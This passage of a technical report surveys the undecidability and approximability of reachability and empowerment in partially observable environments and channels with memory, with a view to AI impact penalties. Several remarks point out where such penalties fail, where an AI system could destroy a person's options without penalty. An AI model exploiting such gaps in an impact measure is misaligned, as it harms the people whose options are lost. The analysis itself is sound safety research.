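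The smallest number of states for which the emptiness problem is undecidable is unknown. Claus showed that it is decidable for two states, and Rote expects that proving it undecidable for five or fewer would need a completely different approach.

### Values arbitrarily close to 1

The small automata depend on tiny differences in probability. With Rote's construction, the solution 1011 would have an acceptance probability only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ above 1/7. A rough estimate would not have to resolve a difference that small, but Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj found in 2010 how to amplify such differences.

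Fijalkow illustrates the method with an automaton that has start, left, right, accepting and rejecting states. It reads two symbols, "check" and "sim".

- From the start, "check" leads to the left or the right state with probability 1/2 each.
- In the left state, "sim" keeps the automaton there with probability x and otherwise returns it to the start.
- In the right state, "sim" keeps it there with probability 1 − x and otherwise returns it to the start.
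- A further "check" leads from the left state to acceptance and from the right state to rejection, and both are final.

If x is at most 1/2, the left state is never more likely than the right, so no word is accepted with probability above 1/2. Suppose instead that x = 0.6. After "check" and ten "sims", the left state is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the right. The automaton has usually returned to the start by then, so only about one round in 325 leads to a decision. But the word can contain thousands of rounds, and about 98% of decisions are acceptances. With 20 "sims" in each round, that rises to about 99.97%. The value is therefore 1, although no finite word is accepted with probability exactly 1.

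Gimbert and Oualhadj replaced "sim" with a complete run of another automaton on some word u, so that x becomes the acceptance probability of u. If any word has an acceptance probability even slightly above 1/2, the new automaton has value 1. Otherwise its value is at most 1/2. An algorithm for the *value-1 problem*, which asks whether an automaton has value 1, would therefore solve the emptiness problem, so the value-1 problem is also undecidable. However, an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a goal with probability exactly 1.

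Rote shows that the amplified version of an automaton with d states needs only 2d + 3 states, and that any bound above 0 can replace 1/2. Amplifying a six-state automaton with fractional outputs gives one with 15 states and six symbols. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee an approximation even for POMDPs with 15 states and six actions. These automata have a fixed starting state, but their transition probabilities vary from case to case, so the result does not apply to a single fixed automaton.

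### Why there is no stopping rule

A program can still approach the reachability value from below. Let vₙ be the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps. A program can compute vₙ for each n, and if the agent observes nothing, the program can do this by trying every sequence of n actions. The values v₁, v₂, v₃, … never decrease and converge to the reachability value.

No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, when to stop increasing the horizon N. If one could calculate an N at which v_N is within 0.4 of the reachability value, then for the automaton with K = 10 and G = 12, v_N would be above 0.59 if the two-counter machine halts and at most 0.005 if it does not. Computing v_N would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The necessary horizon grows faster than any computable function of the POMDP's size.

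The acceptance probability may stay near zero for a long time before it rises. One copy of the five-step run has 28 symbols, including an end marker. After a million symbols of repeated copies, the probability is about 4 in a million, which looks much like the result for a machine that never halts. It exceeds 0.99 only after about a trillion symbols.

If a person in a partially observable building has a better than 90% chance of getting out, a program can therefore confirm this by computing vₙ until it exceeds 0.9. But if an AI system's action has reduced the chance to 90% or less, no program can confirm that in every case, and this is the kind of loss an impact penalty would need to detect.

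Upper bounds would help. Fijalkow and colleagues describe how the model checkers PRISM and Storm, which verify properties of systems with random behaviour, calculate upper and lower bounds by replacing the infinite set of beliefs with a finite one. The bounds are correct, but they need not converge to the value. The theorem implies that no method can guarantee convergence for all POMDPs, because bounds that always converged would provide a stopping rule.

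It makes a surprising difference whether the agent wants to reach a state or to avoid it. Condon and Lipton considered the lowest probability p with which any infinite sequence of actions reaches a given state, again for an agent that observes nothing. They assumed n states and transition probabilities that are fractions with denominators of at most 2n. Every sequence then reaches the state with probability at least p − 1/2ᵏ within

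k · 2ⁿ · (2n)^(2ⁿ)

steps. For three states and k = 10, this is about 134 million steps. The number grows doubly exponentially with n, but a program can calculate it in advance, so it serves as a stopping rule.

The argument considers only which states are possible, ignoring their probabilities. If an agent can avoid the state for 2ⁿ steps from some set of possible starting states, the set of states it may be in must have repeated. The agent can then repeat the actions it took between the two occurrences forever and never reach the state. This argument doesn't work for an agent that wants to reach a state, because its success may depend on tiny differences between probabilities, as in the coin test.

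### POMDPs whose value is easy to find

The theorem shows that no algorithm works for every POMDP, but the value of a particular one is often easy to find. One simple method compares vₙ with the value the agent would have if it could see the state. Seeing the state never lowers the best achievable value, so this value is an upper bound. A program can compute it in polynomial time because the environment is then an ordinary MDP. If vₙ equals the bound, vₙ is the exact value.

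Suppose the person in the dark office thinks the door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and that there is a 0.9 probability that they have the right key. They try to walk into the hall, turn the key in case they are still in the office, and try to walk into the hall again. They reach the hall with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.95. A person who could see the lock would have the same probability, 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.95, so the reachability value is 0.95 and no plan with more than three steps can do better.

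The two bounds do not always meet. In the automaton with "check" and "sim", let x = 1/2. An agent that could see the state would give "check" whenever it was in the left state, and "sim" in the right state until it returned to the start. It would reach acceptance with probability 1, while the best an agent without observations can do is 1/2. The gap remains for every n, and proving that the value is 1/2 takes an argument specific to this automaton. The theorem does not cover fixed horizons, discounted goals, or several classes of POMDPs in which the hidden information is limited.

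## Partially observable environments in which reachability can be computed or approximated

The undecidability theorem assumes an unlimited horizon, a goal to reach, a probability to estimate, and no restriction on how the environment hides its state. If one of these assumptions changes, an algorithm may exist, although it is often slow.

### Fixed horizons and discounting

A designer could limit the question to how likely the person is to get out within n steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether this probability reaches a given threshold is PSPACE-complete if n is at most polynomial in the number of states.

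A program can compute the probability by recursion. At each step it tries every action, adds up the results over all possible observations, and keeps the best total. It stores only one history at a time, so it needs only polynomial memory. But with |A| actions and |O| observations, it may go through (|A| · |O|)ⁿ histories over n steps. For eight actions and a lamp with two colours, a machine that handles a billion histories per second needs about 18 minutes for ten steps and 38 million years for 20.

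The hardness proof uses the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of y₁, there is a value of x₂, and so on, that makes a formula true. In the corresponding POMDP, the environment picks a random clause of the formula and hides it from the agent. The agent sets the x variables, visible coin tosses set the y variables, and the agent reaches the goal if the clause is true. It can do so with probability 1 exactly when the answer to the decision problem is yes. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out that this argument rules out only algorithms with exponentially small error, because when the answer is no, the tosses that make the agent fail may be that rare. The paper also reports that later reductions proved PSPACE-hardness even for approximation to within a constant error.

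Discounting removes the need to choose a horizon. If reaching the goal after T steps counts as 0.99^T, the steps after 459 add less than 0.01 to the total value, so a program can ignore them. The same reasoning gives a stopping point for any discount factor below 1 and any positive error tolerance. Searching all 459-step histories by brute force is still infeasible, and Golowich and colleagues note that deciding whether the discounted value reaches an exact threshold remains undecidable.

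A discount also gives little weight to states that take many steps to reach. In the coin-tossing automaton, the acceptance probability rises only after about a trillion symbols, and a discount of 0.99 makes such a plan worthless. That seems reasonable for a trillion steps, but if each step is one minute, a place one day away has a weight of less than a millionth, and an AI system could cut off access to it almost without penalty.

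### Certain success and lasting safety

Another option is to ask only whether the agent can reach the goal with probability 1. An algorithm can decide this because the exact probabilities no longer matter. It only has to track the *support* of each belief, which is the set of states with positive probability under that belief. There are infinitely many beliefs but at most 2^N − 1 supports for N states.

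Suppose the agent notices when it reaches the goal and then stays there. The algorithm starts by marking every support as good, then repeats two steps until nothing changes.

- At each good support, it allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another good support or to the goal.
- It unmarks a support if, from some state in it, no run of allowed actions can lead to the goal.

An agent whose support is still marked at the end can pick allowed actions at random. Whatever its true state, it has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Each round unmarks at least one support, so the total time is at most exponential in N.

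For example, suppose the person has two keys, A and B, and doesn't know which one fits. The right key works half the time and the wrong one never does, so alternating the keys gets the person out with probability 1. If the wrong key jams the lock permanently, turning either key may make escape impossible, so the algorithm forbids both and answers "no". It still answers "no" if the person can first watch a lamp that shows red with probability 0.8 when A fits and 0.2 when B fits. With enough readings, the person can get out with a probability as close to 1 as they like, but they can never be certain which key fits. An impact measure built on this test would treat a nearly certain escape the same as an impossible one, and would miss a drop in the probability of escape from 0.9 to 0.1.

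For agents that observe nothing, Condon and Lipton's stopping rule already made avoiding a state an easier problem than reaching one. Fijalkow and colleagues report that the same holds with observations, because an algorithm can approximate, for every POMDP, the highest probability with which an agent avoids a harmful state forever. The proof considers the support of the agent's belief after some history, leaving out the very unlikely states. If some policy is sure to avoid harm forever from all the remaining states, the agent is almost safe and the algorithm can stop. Otherwise, the algorithm can calculate a positive lower bound on the chance of harm within the next 2^N steps that holds for every policy. Because this risk accumulates, almost all histories end in harm or near-safety within a computable number of steps.

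The argument fails for reaching a goal because an agent can spend a trillion steps without either failing or getting measurably closer. A designer can therefore approximate how well a person can avoid danger in environments where no algorithm can approximate how well they can reach a goal, such as getting out of a building.

### Policies with little memory

A person cannot remember a trillion steps, so limiting the agent's memory may be more realistic. Fijalkow and colleagues observe that in every POMDP, for any ε > 0, some policy with finite memory comes within ε of the reachability value. Such a policy can copy a near-optimal one for enough steps and then do anything. However, the undecidability theorem implies that no algorithm can calculate how much memory is enough.

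Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2024 that it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with a given small amount of memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Without the memory limit, this is the value-1 problem, which is undecidable.

Such policies often have to rely on randomness. Suppose the person in the dark can press a buzzer, which unlocks the door half the time, or push the door, which sets off a fatal alarm if it is still locked. A person with no memory cannot count their presses, so they must choose between the two actions with the same probabilities at every step. If they push with probability 0.01 and otherwise press the buzzer, they get out with probability 0.495/0.505, or about 0.98. Pushing less often brings this probability as close to 1 as they like, though it never reaches 1.

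However, the result describes a weaker agent. Golowich and colleagues warn that a policy based only on the latest observation may do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and that even finding the best policy of this restricted kind is NP-hard. A memory limit that is too strict would leave out some of a person's options, and an AI system could then destroy those options without penalty.

### Sensors that sometimes reveal everything

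The remaining results concern the same question in restricted environments. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) studies environments in which the agent sometimes learns the exact state. A POMDP is *revealing* if every transition into a state can produce a signal that no other state produces.

After such a signal, the belief contains a single state and the earlier history no longer matters. If each step reveals the state with probability at least 0.1, the chance of going 100 steps without a reveal is less than 0.00003. The undecidability proof depends on long records during which the agent never learns how the coin tosses have gone, and these are very unlikely here. Asadi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that exponential time is enough to approximate the value of reachability and of more complicated goals, such as visiting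 a place again and again.

A theorem from September 2026 concerns long-run averages, such as the share of time a person can spend in rooms of their choice. Approximating the best long-run average in a revealing POMDP is EXPTIME-complete. The approximation algorithm turns the average into a reachability value in two stages.

The algorithm first finds *end components*, which are sets of belief supports, with some actions allowed at each, where the agent can stay forever and get from any support to any other. Within a maximal end component, the best long-run average is the same for every starting belief. This can be shown by comparing two copies of the process that start with different beliefs. The first follows a good policy until a signal reveals its state. The second waits until a signal reveals its own state, travels to the state revealed in the first copy, and follows the same policy from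 there. The detour takes a limited time, so its effect on the long-run average vanishes.

The algorithm then adds a "commit" action, which is available whenever a signal reveals the state. Committing leads either to a goal or to a dead end, and the probability of reaching the goal equals the best average the agent can secure from that state by staying in an end component. The reachability value of this new POMDP equals the long-run average of the original.

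The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether an agent can stay safe with probability 1 in an ordinary POMDP. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step in safe states and 0 in unsafe states, which it can never leave. For every transition, the proof adds one version that reveals the new state and another that visibly sends the agent back to the start. If the agent can stay safe with probability 1, its best average reward is 1. Otherwise, under every policy, the agent keeps restarting until it is trapped, which happens with probability 1, so its average reward is 0. An algorithm that estimates the best average reward with a guaranteed error below 1/2 could distinguish these cases, so even a rough estimate is EXPTIME-hard to compute.

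### Hidden facts that stay known once learned

The building with the lamp is not revealing, because the lamp beside the locked door never reveals anything for certain. The building belongs to the class of *posterior-deterministic* POMDPs, which Fijalkow and colleagues introduced in February 2026. In these POMDPs, the current state, the action and the resulting observation together determine the next state. Transitions can still be random, as long as the observation shows which outcome occurred. For example, a key may break 10% of the time if the person can feel it break.

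In such a POMDP, an agent that knows the current state knows the state from then on, and belief supports never grow. The class includes every environment in which the agent sees everything except one hidden fact that never changes. If transitions and observations are deterministic, only finitely many beliefs can arise, so a program can list them. In the wider class there may be infinitely many beliefs, but an algorithm can still approximate the reachability value to any accuracy.

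The standard example is the Tiger problem, which Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra popularised in 1998. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent can open a door, which ends the game, or listen, which indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Both sides are equally likely at first, and each sound shifts the agent's belief about where the tiger is.

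A program could build a growing tree of every possible sequence of actions and observations. As the tree grew, the best probability of finding the prize would rise towards 1, but some branches would consist of listening forever, and the program could not compute their value from the tree alone. The algorithm by Fijalkow and colleagues replaces these branches with three operations.

- *Split.* Listening keeps both sides possible, so the two-state support forms an end component. Because the sounds are distributed differently in the two states, an agent that listens long enough can tell them apart with any confidence it wants. The algorithm therefore treats the agent as if it knew the side. The value is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1, and a single split replaces the infinite branches.
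- *Exit.* If the agent were deaf and each sound had probability 1/2, listening would teach it nothing. Only finitely many beliefs can arise in such a component, so the algorithm tries every way of leaving it from each of them. Here the agent can only guess a door, and the value is 1/2.
- *Cut.* Suppose the tiger growls half the time if it is on the left and never if it is on the right. A growl settles the matter, but continued silence never quite does. The algorithm deletes a state once its probability falls below ε/(2N). With four states (two for the tiger's side, one for winning and one for losing) and ε = 0.01, this happens after ten silences.

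Splits and cuts both shrink the support, which never grows, so they can happen at most N − 1 times along any branch. All the cuts together change the value by at most ε/2. Exits are harder to bound because the agent may return to a component it has left. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the tree still makes measurable progress within every 2^(N+1) levels, whatever the agent does.

The theorem gives only a very weak bound on running time, because the tree may need doubly exponential depth, which would make its size triply exponential. The Tiger problem needs only one split, but the theorem does not guarantee that larger problems behave as well.

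### Planning from recent history

An agent can sometimes rely on recent history instead of its whole past. For example, if a camera shows the exact state with a delay of three steps, the agent needs to remember only the latest picture and the three actions it has taken since the moment shown. Two groups have extended this idea to noisy observations, but only for fixed horizons, so their algorithms address the PSPACE-hard problem and not the undecidable one.

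Golowich and colleagues require that different beliefs lead to visibly different observations. A POMDP is *γ-observable* if, for any two beliefs b and b′, the resulting distributions of the next reading differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do:

Σ_y | P(y | b) − P(y | b′) | ≥ γ · Σ_x | b(x) − b′(x) |

A sensor satisfies this condition with γ = 1/2 if it shows the true state half the time and a random state the other half. The condition does not restrict how states change.

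Suppose two observers see the same actions and readings, but one starts with the correct belief and the other starts by thinking that all states are equally likely. Golowich and colleagues prove that in a γ-observable POMDP the expected difference between their beliefs shrinks exponentially with time. An agent can therefore compute nearly the right belief from only its last L actions and readings, by starting from the uniform belief L steps ago. The algorithm treats each possible window of L steps as a state and works backwards from the horizon. In the building with such a sensor, which has eight actions and eight readings, there would be about a billion windows if five steps were enough, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ histories of 50 steps.

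For S states and a horizon H, the window must be about log(SH/ε)/γ⁴ steps long, up to a constant factor. With fixed γ and ε, the running time is *quasipolynomial*. If K is the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, the time is K raised to a multiple of log K, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. But the constants matter a great deal. In the proof, the difference between the beliefs shrinks by a factor of only 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, so for γ = 1/2 the guaranteed window is longer than 10¹³ steps. The beliefs may well converge much faster in practice, but a designer would have to show this separately.

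Planning can still be hard when any two *states* produce different readings. In an example from Golowich and colleagues, two states stand for each clause of a formula. In one state the agent sees a random number from half of a list, and in the other a random number from the other half. If the environment switches between the two at random, the numbers are evenly distributed whatever the clause is. The agent then has to satisfy a clause it cannot identify, and a sufficiently accurate planning algorithm would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

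*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) shows that a condition weaker than γ-observability is enough for quasipolynomial-time planning. A POMDP is *ρ-decodable* if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Suppose the person sees which room they are in but gets no sign of whether the door is locked. Each room fits two states, so a random guess between them is right half the time and ρ is 1/2. This environment is not γ-observable for any γ above zero, because the person's observations are the same whether the door is locked or unlocked.

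The algorithm treats each guess as coming either from a source that is always right, with probability ρ/2, or from one that may be wrong. A guess from the first source reveals the state, but the agent cannot tell which guesses were reveals. If it knew that the last reveal came q steps ago, it could start from the state guessed then and update its belief from there. Its actual belief is a weighted average of the beliefs for each possible q. The algorithm therefore stores the last L steps and a rounded list of the weights. Older events can still affect the weights, so the method does not require the agent to forget them.

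The window length is (2/ρ) · ln(4H²/ε), which has no huge constant. For ρ = 1/2, a horizon of 1,000 steps and an error of 0.01, it is 80 steps. The program also has to record the guesses, so with 16 states, eight actions and eight readings there are 1,024⁸⁰ windows, or about 10²⁴¹. This calculation is infeasible, even though quasipolynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth.

### How much faster a planner could be

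Golowich and colleagues proved that their running time is nearly the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis is widely believed but unproven.

As in the reduction for empowerment, the agent goes through many trials, each with a randomly drawn clause of a 3-SAT formula with n variables. The agent sets √(γn) variables per step, so a trial takes √(n/γ) steps. At every step, the sensor shows the true state, including the clause, with probability γ, and a random state otherwise. An agent that learns the clause can always satisfy it. But the sensor shows nothing useful during an entire trial with probability at least e^(−2√(γn)), and the agent then has to choose an assignment without knowing the clause. With about n³ · e^(2√(γn)) trials, the agent can succeed in all of them with probability 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 if it is not.

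The size K of this POMDP is roughly n⁷ · e^(2√(γn)). For a fixed γ, log K grows like √n, so n grows like (log K)². If 3-SAT needed time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, planning would need time K^(c′ log K) for some constant c′ > 0. The algorithm achieves a running time of this form.

Brunner and colleagues give a general rule for carrying such bounds over to the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Suppose a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance with a parameter of at most about s^b, and takes time 2^O(s^α) for some α below 1. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm then solves the target problem in time 2 to the power of the parameter raised to 1/b − δ, for any δ > 0, even with an extra factor polynomial in the instance's size. Here the parameter is log K, and both b and α are 1/2. The rule therefore excludes every running time of the form

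2^O((log K)^(2−δ)) = K^O((log K)^(1−δ))

Polynomial time is still impossible under this hypothesis, and the exponent must grow almost as fast as log K. The hypothesis no longer rules out an improvement from K^(log K) to K^(log K / log log K), but that would help little. Dobson and colleagues prove that every γ-observable POMDP is γ²/9-decodable, so the bound also applies to decodable POMDPs.

### Which conditions a real setting might meet

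Sensors that either report correctly or report nothing are common, and Asadi and colleagues use them as their main application. If 20 door sensors each work 90% of the time, independently, all 20 report in about 12% of steps. A building is therefore revealing if such sensors cover every fact that can change. A single unmonitored lock that can change is enough to break this condition.

The posterior-deterministic class covers hidden facts that never change, such as which of two keys opens a door or which of several known designs a machine follows, even if the evidence about them is always unreliable. It does not cover a lock that somebody else may turn unseen or, in most cases, what another person knows or intends, because these can change without any observation that shows how.

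A program can check both conditions with a pass or two through the table of transitions, but only if the table is exact. Both require certain probabilities to be exactly zero, which no amount of data can establish. If a "revealing" signal occurs in the wrong state even once in a million times, the POMDP is not revealing and the theorem does not apply.

Observability and decodability do not have this weakness, because a small change in the sensor changes γ or ρ only slightly. Decodability is easier for a designer to check. Dobson and colleagues show that computing the best γ is NP-hard, whereas the best ρ and the guessing rule that achieves it can be computed in polynomial time with a linear program. Every POMDP is decodable to some degree, since a random guess among S states is right with probability 1/S, so what matters is how large ρ is. With ten unmonitored yes-or-no facts, ρ falls to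 1/1,024 and the window is 512 times as long as with one such fact.

Golowich and colleagues defend conditions on observations because people can often add better sensors but can rarely change how the world works. But if an impact measure concerns what a person can reach using their own observations, adding sensors that only the AI system can read leaves the calculation as hard as before.

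## Empowerment over an unlimited horizon when the environment has hidden memory

When the state is hidden and the horizon is unlimited, no algorithm can compute every agent's empowerment, just as no algorithm can compute every reachability value. The closest published results are about noisy communication channels with memory. They concern how many bits per step a sender can transmit over a very long time, whereas empowerment concerns a single later sensor reading, so connecting the two requires a further argument.

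### The environment as a channel with memory

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the capacity of a memoryless channel, where each output depends only on the current input. The *trapdoor channel* is a standard example of a channel with memory. A box contains one ball, marked 0 or 1. The sender drops in a second marked ball, and one of the two, picked at random, falls out to the receiver. The other stays in the box and affects the next output.

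The general model is a *finite-state channel*, which has a finite set of memory states. The current state and the input determine the probability of each output and each next state. A listed POMDP is a finite-state channel with actions as inputs, sensor readings as outputs and the hidden state as the memory.

The capacity of such a channel is a rate. It is the largest number of bits per step that a sender can transmit over long periods with an error probability that approaches zero. For a large class of channels, called *information-stable*, it equals

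C = lim (1/N) · max I(X₁ … X_N; Y₁ … Y_N), as N grows without limit

Here I is the mutual information between the whole input sequence and the whole output sequence, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on input sequences. For any fixed N, a program can compute this maximum by treating each input sequence as a single input, so the difficulty is in computing the limit as N goes to infinity.

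### An intercom that works in one room

Suppose the person in the dark building carries an intercom. At every step they make a move and say "0" or "1". In the hall, the intercom transmits what they say. Everywhere else it transmits a random bit, and neither the person nor the listener can tell which of the two it is transmitting.

In *Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable*, Elkouss and Pérez-García (2016) used channels of this kind to prove that no algorithm can compute the capacity of every finite-state channel to within 1/5. This holds even for channels with ten inputs, two outputs and 62 memory states, each fully described by a table of 39,680 fractions.

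In Elkouss and Pérez-García's construction, each input consists of a PFA symbol, which corresponds to the person's move, and a data bit. The channel outputs the data bit if the PFA is in an accepting state and a random bit otherwise. The PFA also has a "freeze" symbol, which leaves its state unchanged, and a "reset" symbol, which returns it to the start. They prove that the capacity of this channel equals the PFA's value, the supremum of its acceptance probabilities.

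To see that the capacity is at least the value, suppose that some list of 100 moves takes the person to the hall with probability 0.9. They make these moves, stand still for 10,000 steps while talking, return to the start and repeat the cycle. On average, the listener receives every bit from the long stop correctly in nine cycles out of ten, and only noise in the other. Each cycle conveys at least 0.9 · 10,000 − 1 = 8,999 bits in 10,101 steps, or about 0.89 bits per step. An error-correcting code spread over many cycles corrects for the cycles that fail. Longer stops bring the rate as close to 0.9 as the person likes, and better lists of moves bring it close to the value.

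The capacity cannot be higher than the value, because at any step the person is in the hall with at most that probability, and otherwise the output is a coin toss. Standing still or returning to the start does not raise this limit, because a pause changes nothing and only the moves after a return count.

Without the reset symbol, the capacity can be far below the value. Suppose the person's first move takes them to the hall or to a sealed storeroom, with probability 1/2 each, and they can never leave either. The value is 1/2, but the capacity is zero. Half the time the listener hears only noise, so even with just two possible messages, they pick the wrong one with probability at least 1/4, whatever the code. The formula with the limit would give 1/2, which is wrong here because this channel is not information-stable. A reset lets the person try again, so bad luck affects only one cycle. If,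 without the freeze symbol, the person could spend only one step in the hall per visit, a plan that took a trillion steps to get there would convey at most about one bit per trillion steps.

The rest of the proof uses the undecidability of the PFA's value. Gimbert and Oualhadj's amplification produces automata whose value is either 1 or at most 1/2, and no algorithm can decide which. The capacity of the corresponding channel is also either 1 or at most 1/2. Estimating it with an error of at most 1/5 would distinguish these cases, so no algorithm can do that either. The channel has 62 states, made up of two copies of a 27-state automaton based on work by Mika Hirvensalo, plus eight others. Each of its ten inputs pairs one of five control symbols, including freeze and reset, with a data bit of 0 or 1.

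Elkouss and Pérez-García expected that smaller channels would be enough. Applying the same construction to Rote's 15-state automata with six symbols gives channels with 15 memory states and 16 inputs. Condon and Lipton's automata raise the error bound from 1/5 to 1/2, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2 for channels with enough states. The same bound holds for the reachability value.

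### A probability that may be zero

A different kind of impossibility arises with only two memory states. In *Shannon Meets Turing*, Boche, Schaefer and Poor (2020) consider a line that is either clear or crackling. A clear line transmits every bit correctly, while a crackling one flips each bit with a fixed probability, say 0.11. After each step, the line switches condition with probability λ.

If λ is zero, the line never changes condition, so its capacity is 1 if it starts clear and about 0.5 if it starts crackling. For any λ above zero, the line spends half its time in each condition in the long run, so its capacity is the same whichever way it starts. The difference between the two capacities therefore drops abruptly from about 0.5 to 0 once λ is above zero.

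Boche and colleagues connect this jump to the halting problem. For a given program, let λ be 1/2ˡ if the program halts after l steps, and zero if it never halts. Running the program for long enough gives λ to any accuracy. If it hasn't halted after 20 steps, for example, λ must be below 1/2²⁰. If an algorithm could turn such approximations of λ into approximations of the capacity, one could run the program while computing the two capacities ever more accurately. Eventually, either the program would halt or the capacities would turn out to differ, which would prove that it never halts. This would solve the halting problem.

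This theorem covers much smaller channels than Elkouss and Pérez-García's, but it assumes that the algorithm receives the probabilities as successive approximations. If a table lists λ as an exact fraction, a program can check whether it is zero. Elkouss and Pérez-García's theorem holds even when the probabilities are given exactly.

Designers who estimate probabilities from data are in the situation that Boche and colleagues describe. However, the jump has little bearing on what a person can do in a lifetime. If λ is 10⁻¹², a line that starts clear has about a one in a thousand chance of changing during the first billion steps, yet it has the same capacity as a line that starts crackling.

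### Senders who see the output

A channel has *feedback* if the sender sees each output before choosing the next input, as an agent does when it can react to its sensors. Feedback does not increase the capacity of a channel without memory, but it can greatly increase the capacity of one with memory. Suppose the person with the intercom can hear what the listener hears. If a bit comes out differently from what they said, they know they are not in the hall, and they go back and try again. Once they are in the hall, they never hear a mistake, so they stay there. Given enough time, they are almost certain to reach the hall, and from then on they can transmit one bit per step. The feedback capacity of this channel is therefore 1 whenever some list of moves has a positive chance of reaching the hall, and a simple search can check whether such a list exists. The proof by Elkouss and Pérez-García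 does not carry over to senders with feedback.

Information theorists measure communication with feedback by *directed information*:

I(X → Y) = Σₜ I(X₁ … Xₜ; Yₜ | Y₁ … Yₜ₋₁)

Directed information is a sum over time steps. Each term measures how much the inputs so far reveal about the latest output, given the earlier outputs. Mutual information also counts the influence of outputs on later inputs. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) uses directed information to define empowerment for agents that react to their environment. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) applies directed information to the whole path of states and derives a recursion that adds it up step by step, which is possible because the states are visible.

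With hidden states, feedback capacity can be hard to compute too. *Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback* (Grigorescu, Boche and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can compute the feedback capacity of every *unifilar* channel, even with two inputs, two outputs and two states. In a unifilar channel, the old state, the input and the output together determine the new state. The same condition defines posterior-deterministic POMDPs, whose reachability value an algorithm can approximate. The 2022 proof also depends on a jump when a probability leaves zero, so it again concerns probabilities given as approximations. The feedback capacity of an individual channel can be much easier to find. Haim Permuter and colleagues showed in 2008 that for the trapdoor channel it is the base-2 logarithm of the golden ratio, or about 0.69 bits per step. The trapdoor channel's capacity without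 feedback was still unknown in 2022.

Majumdar (2026), in *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb*, considers unifilar channels whose probabilities are exact fractions. The main theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every such channel and every fraction q, whether the feedback capacity is at least q. However, the published proof has a gap, because it relies on a reduction in the paper's opening section, and that section only states the problem.

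Even with a complete proof, the theorem would be weaker than a result ruling out approximation. If a capacity is exactly 1/2, an algorithm could compute it to a million digits and still be unable to confirm that it is at least 1/2, because the true value might be slightly lower. The threshold question can therefore be undecidable even when an algorithm can approximate the capacity to any desired accuracy, as happens with the discounted value of a POMDP. Majumdar leaves open whether an algorithm can distinguish feedback capacities above q + ε from those below q − ε. Without feedback, the theorem by Elkouss and Pérez-García rules out such an algorithm when q is 3/4 and ε is below 1/4.

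Majumdar does prove in full a more modest result, that no single horizon works for all channels. The proof uses two channels that output 0 for the first N + 1 steps, whatever the sender does. After that, one transmits every bit correctly and the other outputs random bits. Their feedback capacities are 1 and 0, but any calculation with a horizon of N + 1 steps or fewer gives the same result for both. These channels have N + 2 states, though, so a program could choose a long enough horizon for each one by counting its states.

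### From a rate to a single reading

None of these theorems applies directly to n-step empowerment, which depends only on the final reading and is a total, not a rate per step. If an agent can set a lamp only once, at the first step, the capacity is zero because one bit spread over unlimited time is a rate of zero. But the agent's n-step empowerment is 1 bit for every n. For the person with the intercom, the capacity can be larger than the empowerment. If the value is 1/2, the capacity is 0.5 bits per step, but the final output matches the last bit they said with probability at most 3/4. Their empowerment at any horizon is therefore at most 1 − h(1/4), or about 0.19 bits, where h is the binary entropy.

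The following derivation, made for this report, shows that empowerment is nevertheless uncomputable over an unlimited horizon. Because n-step empowerment may rise or fall as n grows, "unlimited-horizon empowerment" here means its supremum over all n.

Any PFA can be turned into an environment in which the agent chooses the input symbols. The sensor shows "nothing" until the agent takes one of two further actions, "submit 0" or "submit 1". If the automaton is in an accepting state when the agent submits, the sensor shows the submitted bit forever. Otherwise, it shows "nothing" forever. In both cases, later actions have no effect.

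Suppose some word of m symbols is accepted with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent enters this word and then submits 0 or 1 with equal probability. After m + 1 steps, the sensor shows the submitted bit with probability at least 1 − δ, and otherwise shows "nothing". The reading therefore carries at least 1 − δ bits, so the empowerment is at least this large at this horizon and every longer one.

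Now suppose every word has an acceptance probability of at most δ, where δ is no more than 1/2. The agent fixes its actions in advance, so the symbols before its first submission form a single word. Whatever it does, the sensor ends up showing a bit with probability at most δ. As in the reduction from 3-SAT, learning whether a bit appears conveys at most h(δ) bits, and learning which one adds at most δ. At every horizon, the empowerment is therefore at most

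h(δ) + δ

For δ up to 0.17, this is less than 1 − δ, so the two cases do not overlap. For any δ above zero, Condon and Lipton's construction gives automata that always fall into one of the two cases, and no algorithm can decide which. With the constants used earlier, if a two-counter machine halts, some word has an acceptance probability above 0.99, and empowerment is above 0.99 bits at some horizon. If the machine does not halt, no word has an acceptance probability above 0.005, and empowerment never rises above about 0.05 bits. An algorithm that computed unlimited-horizon empowerment with an error below 0.46 bits would therefore solve the halting problem.

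The empowerment in this environment also has an exact formula. Let v be the highest acceptance probability of any word with fewer than n symbols. Every sequence of n actions has the same effect on the final reading as a random choice among three: never submitting, entering the best word and submitting 0, or entering it and submitting 1. Maximising the information over these three gives

E = log₂(1 + 2^(1 − h(v)/v))

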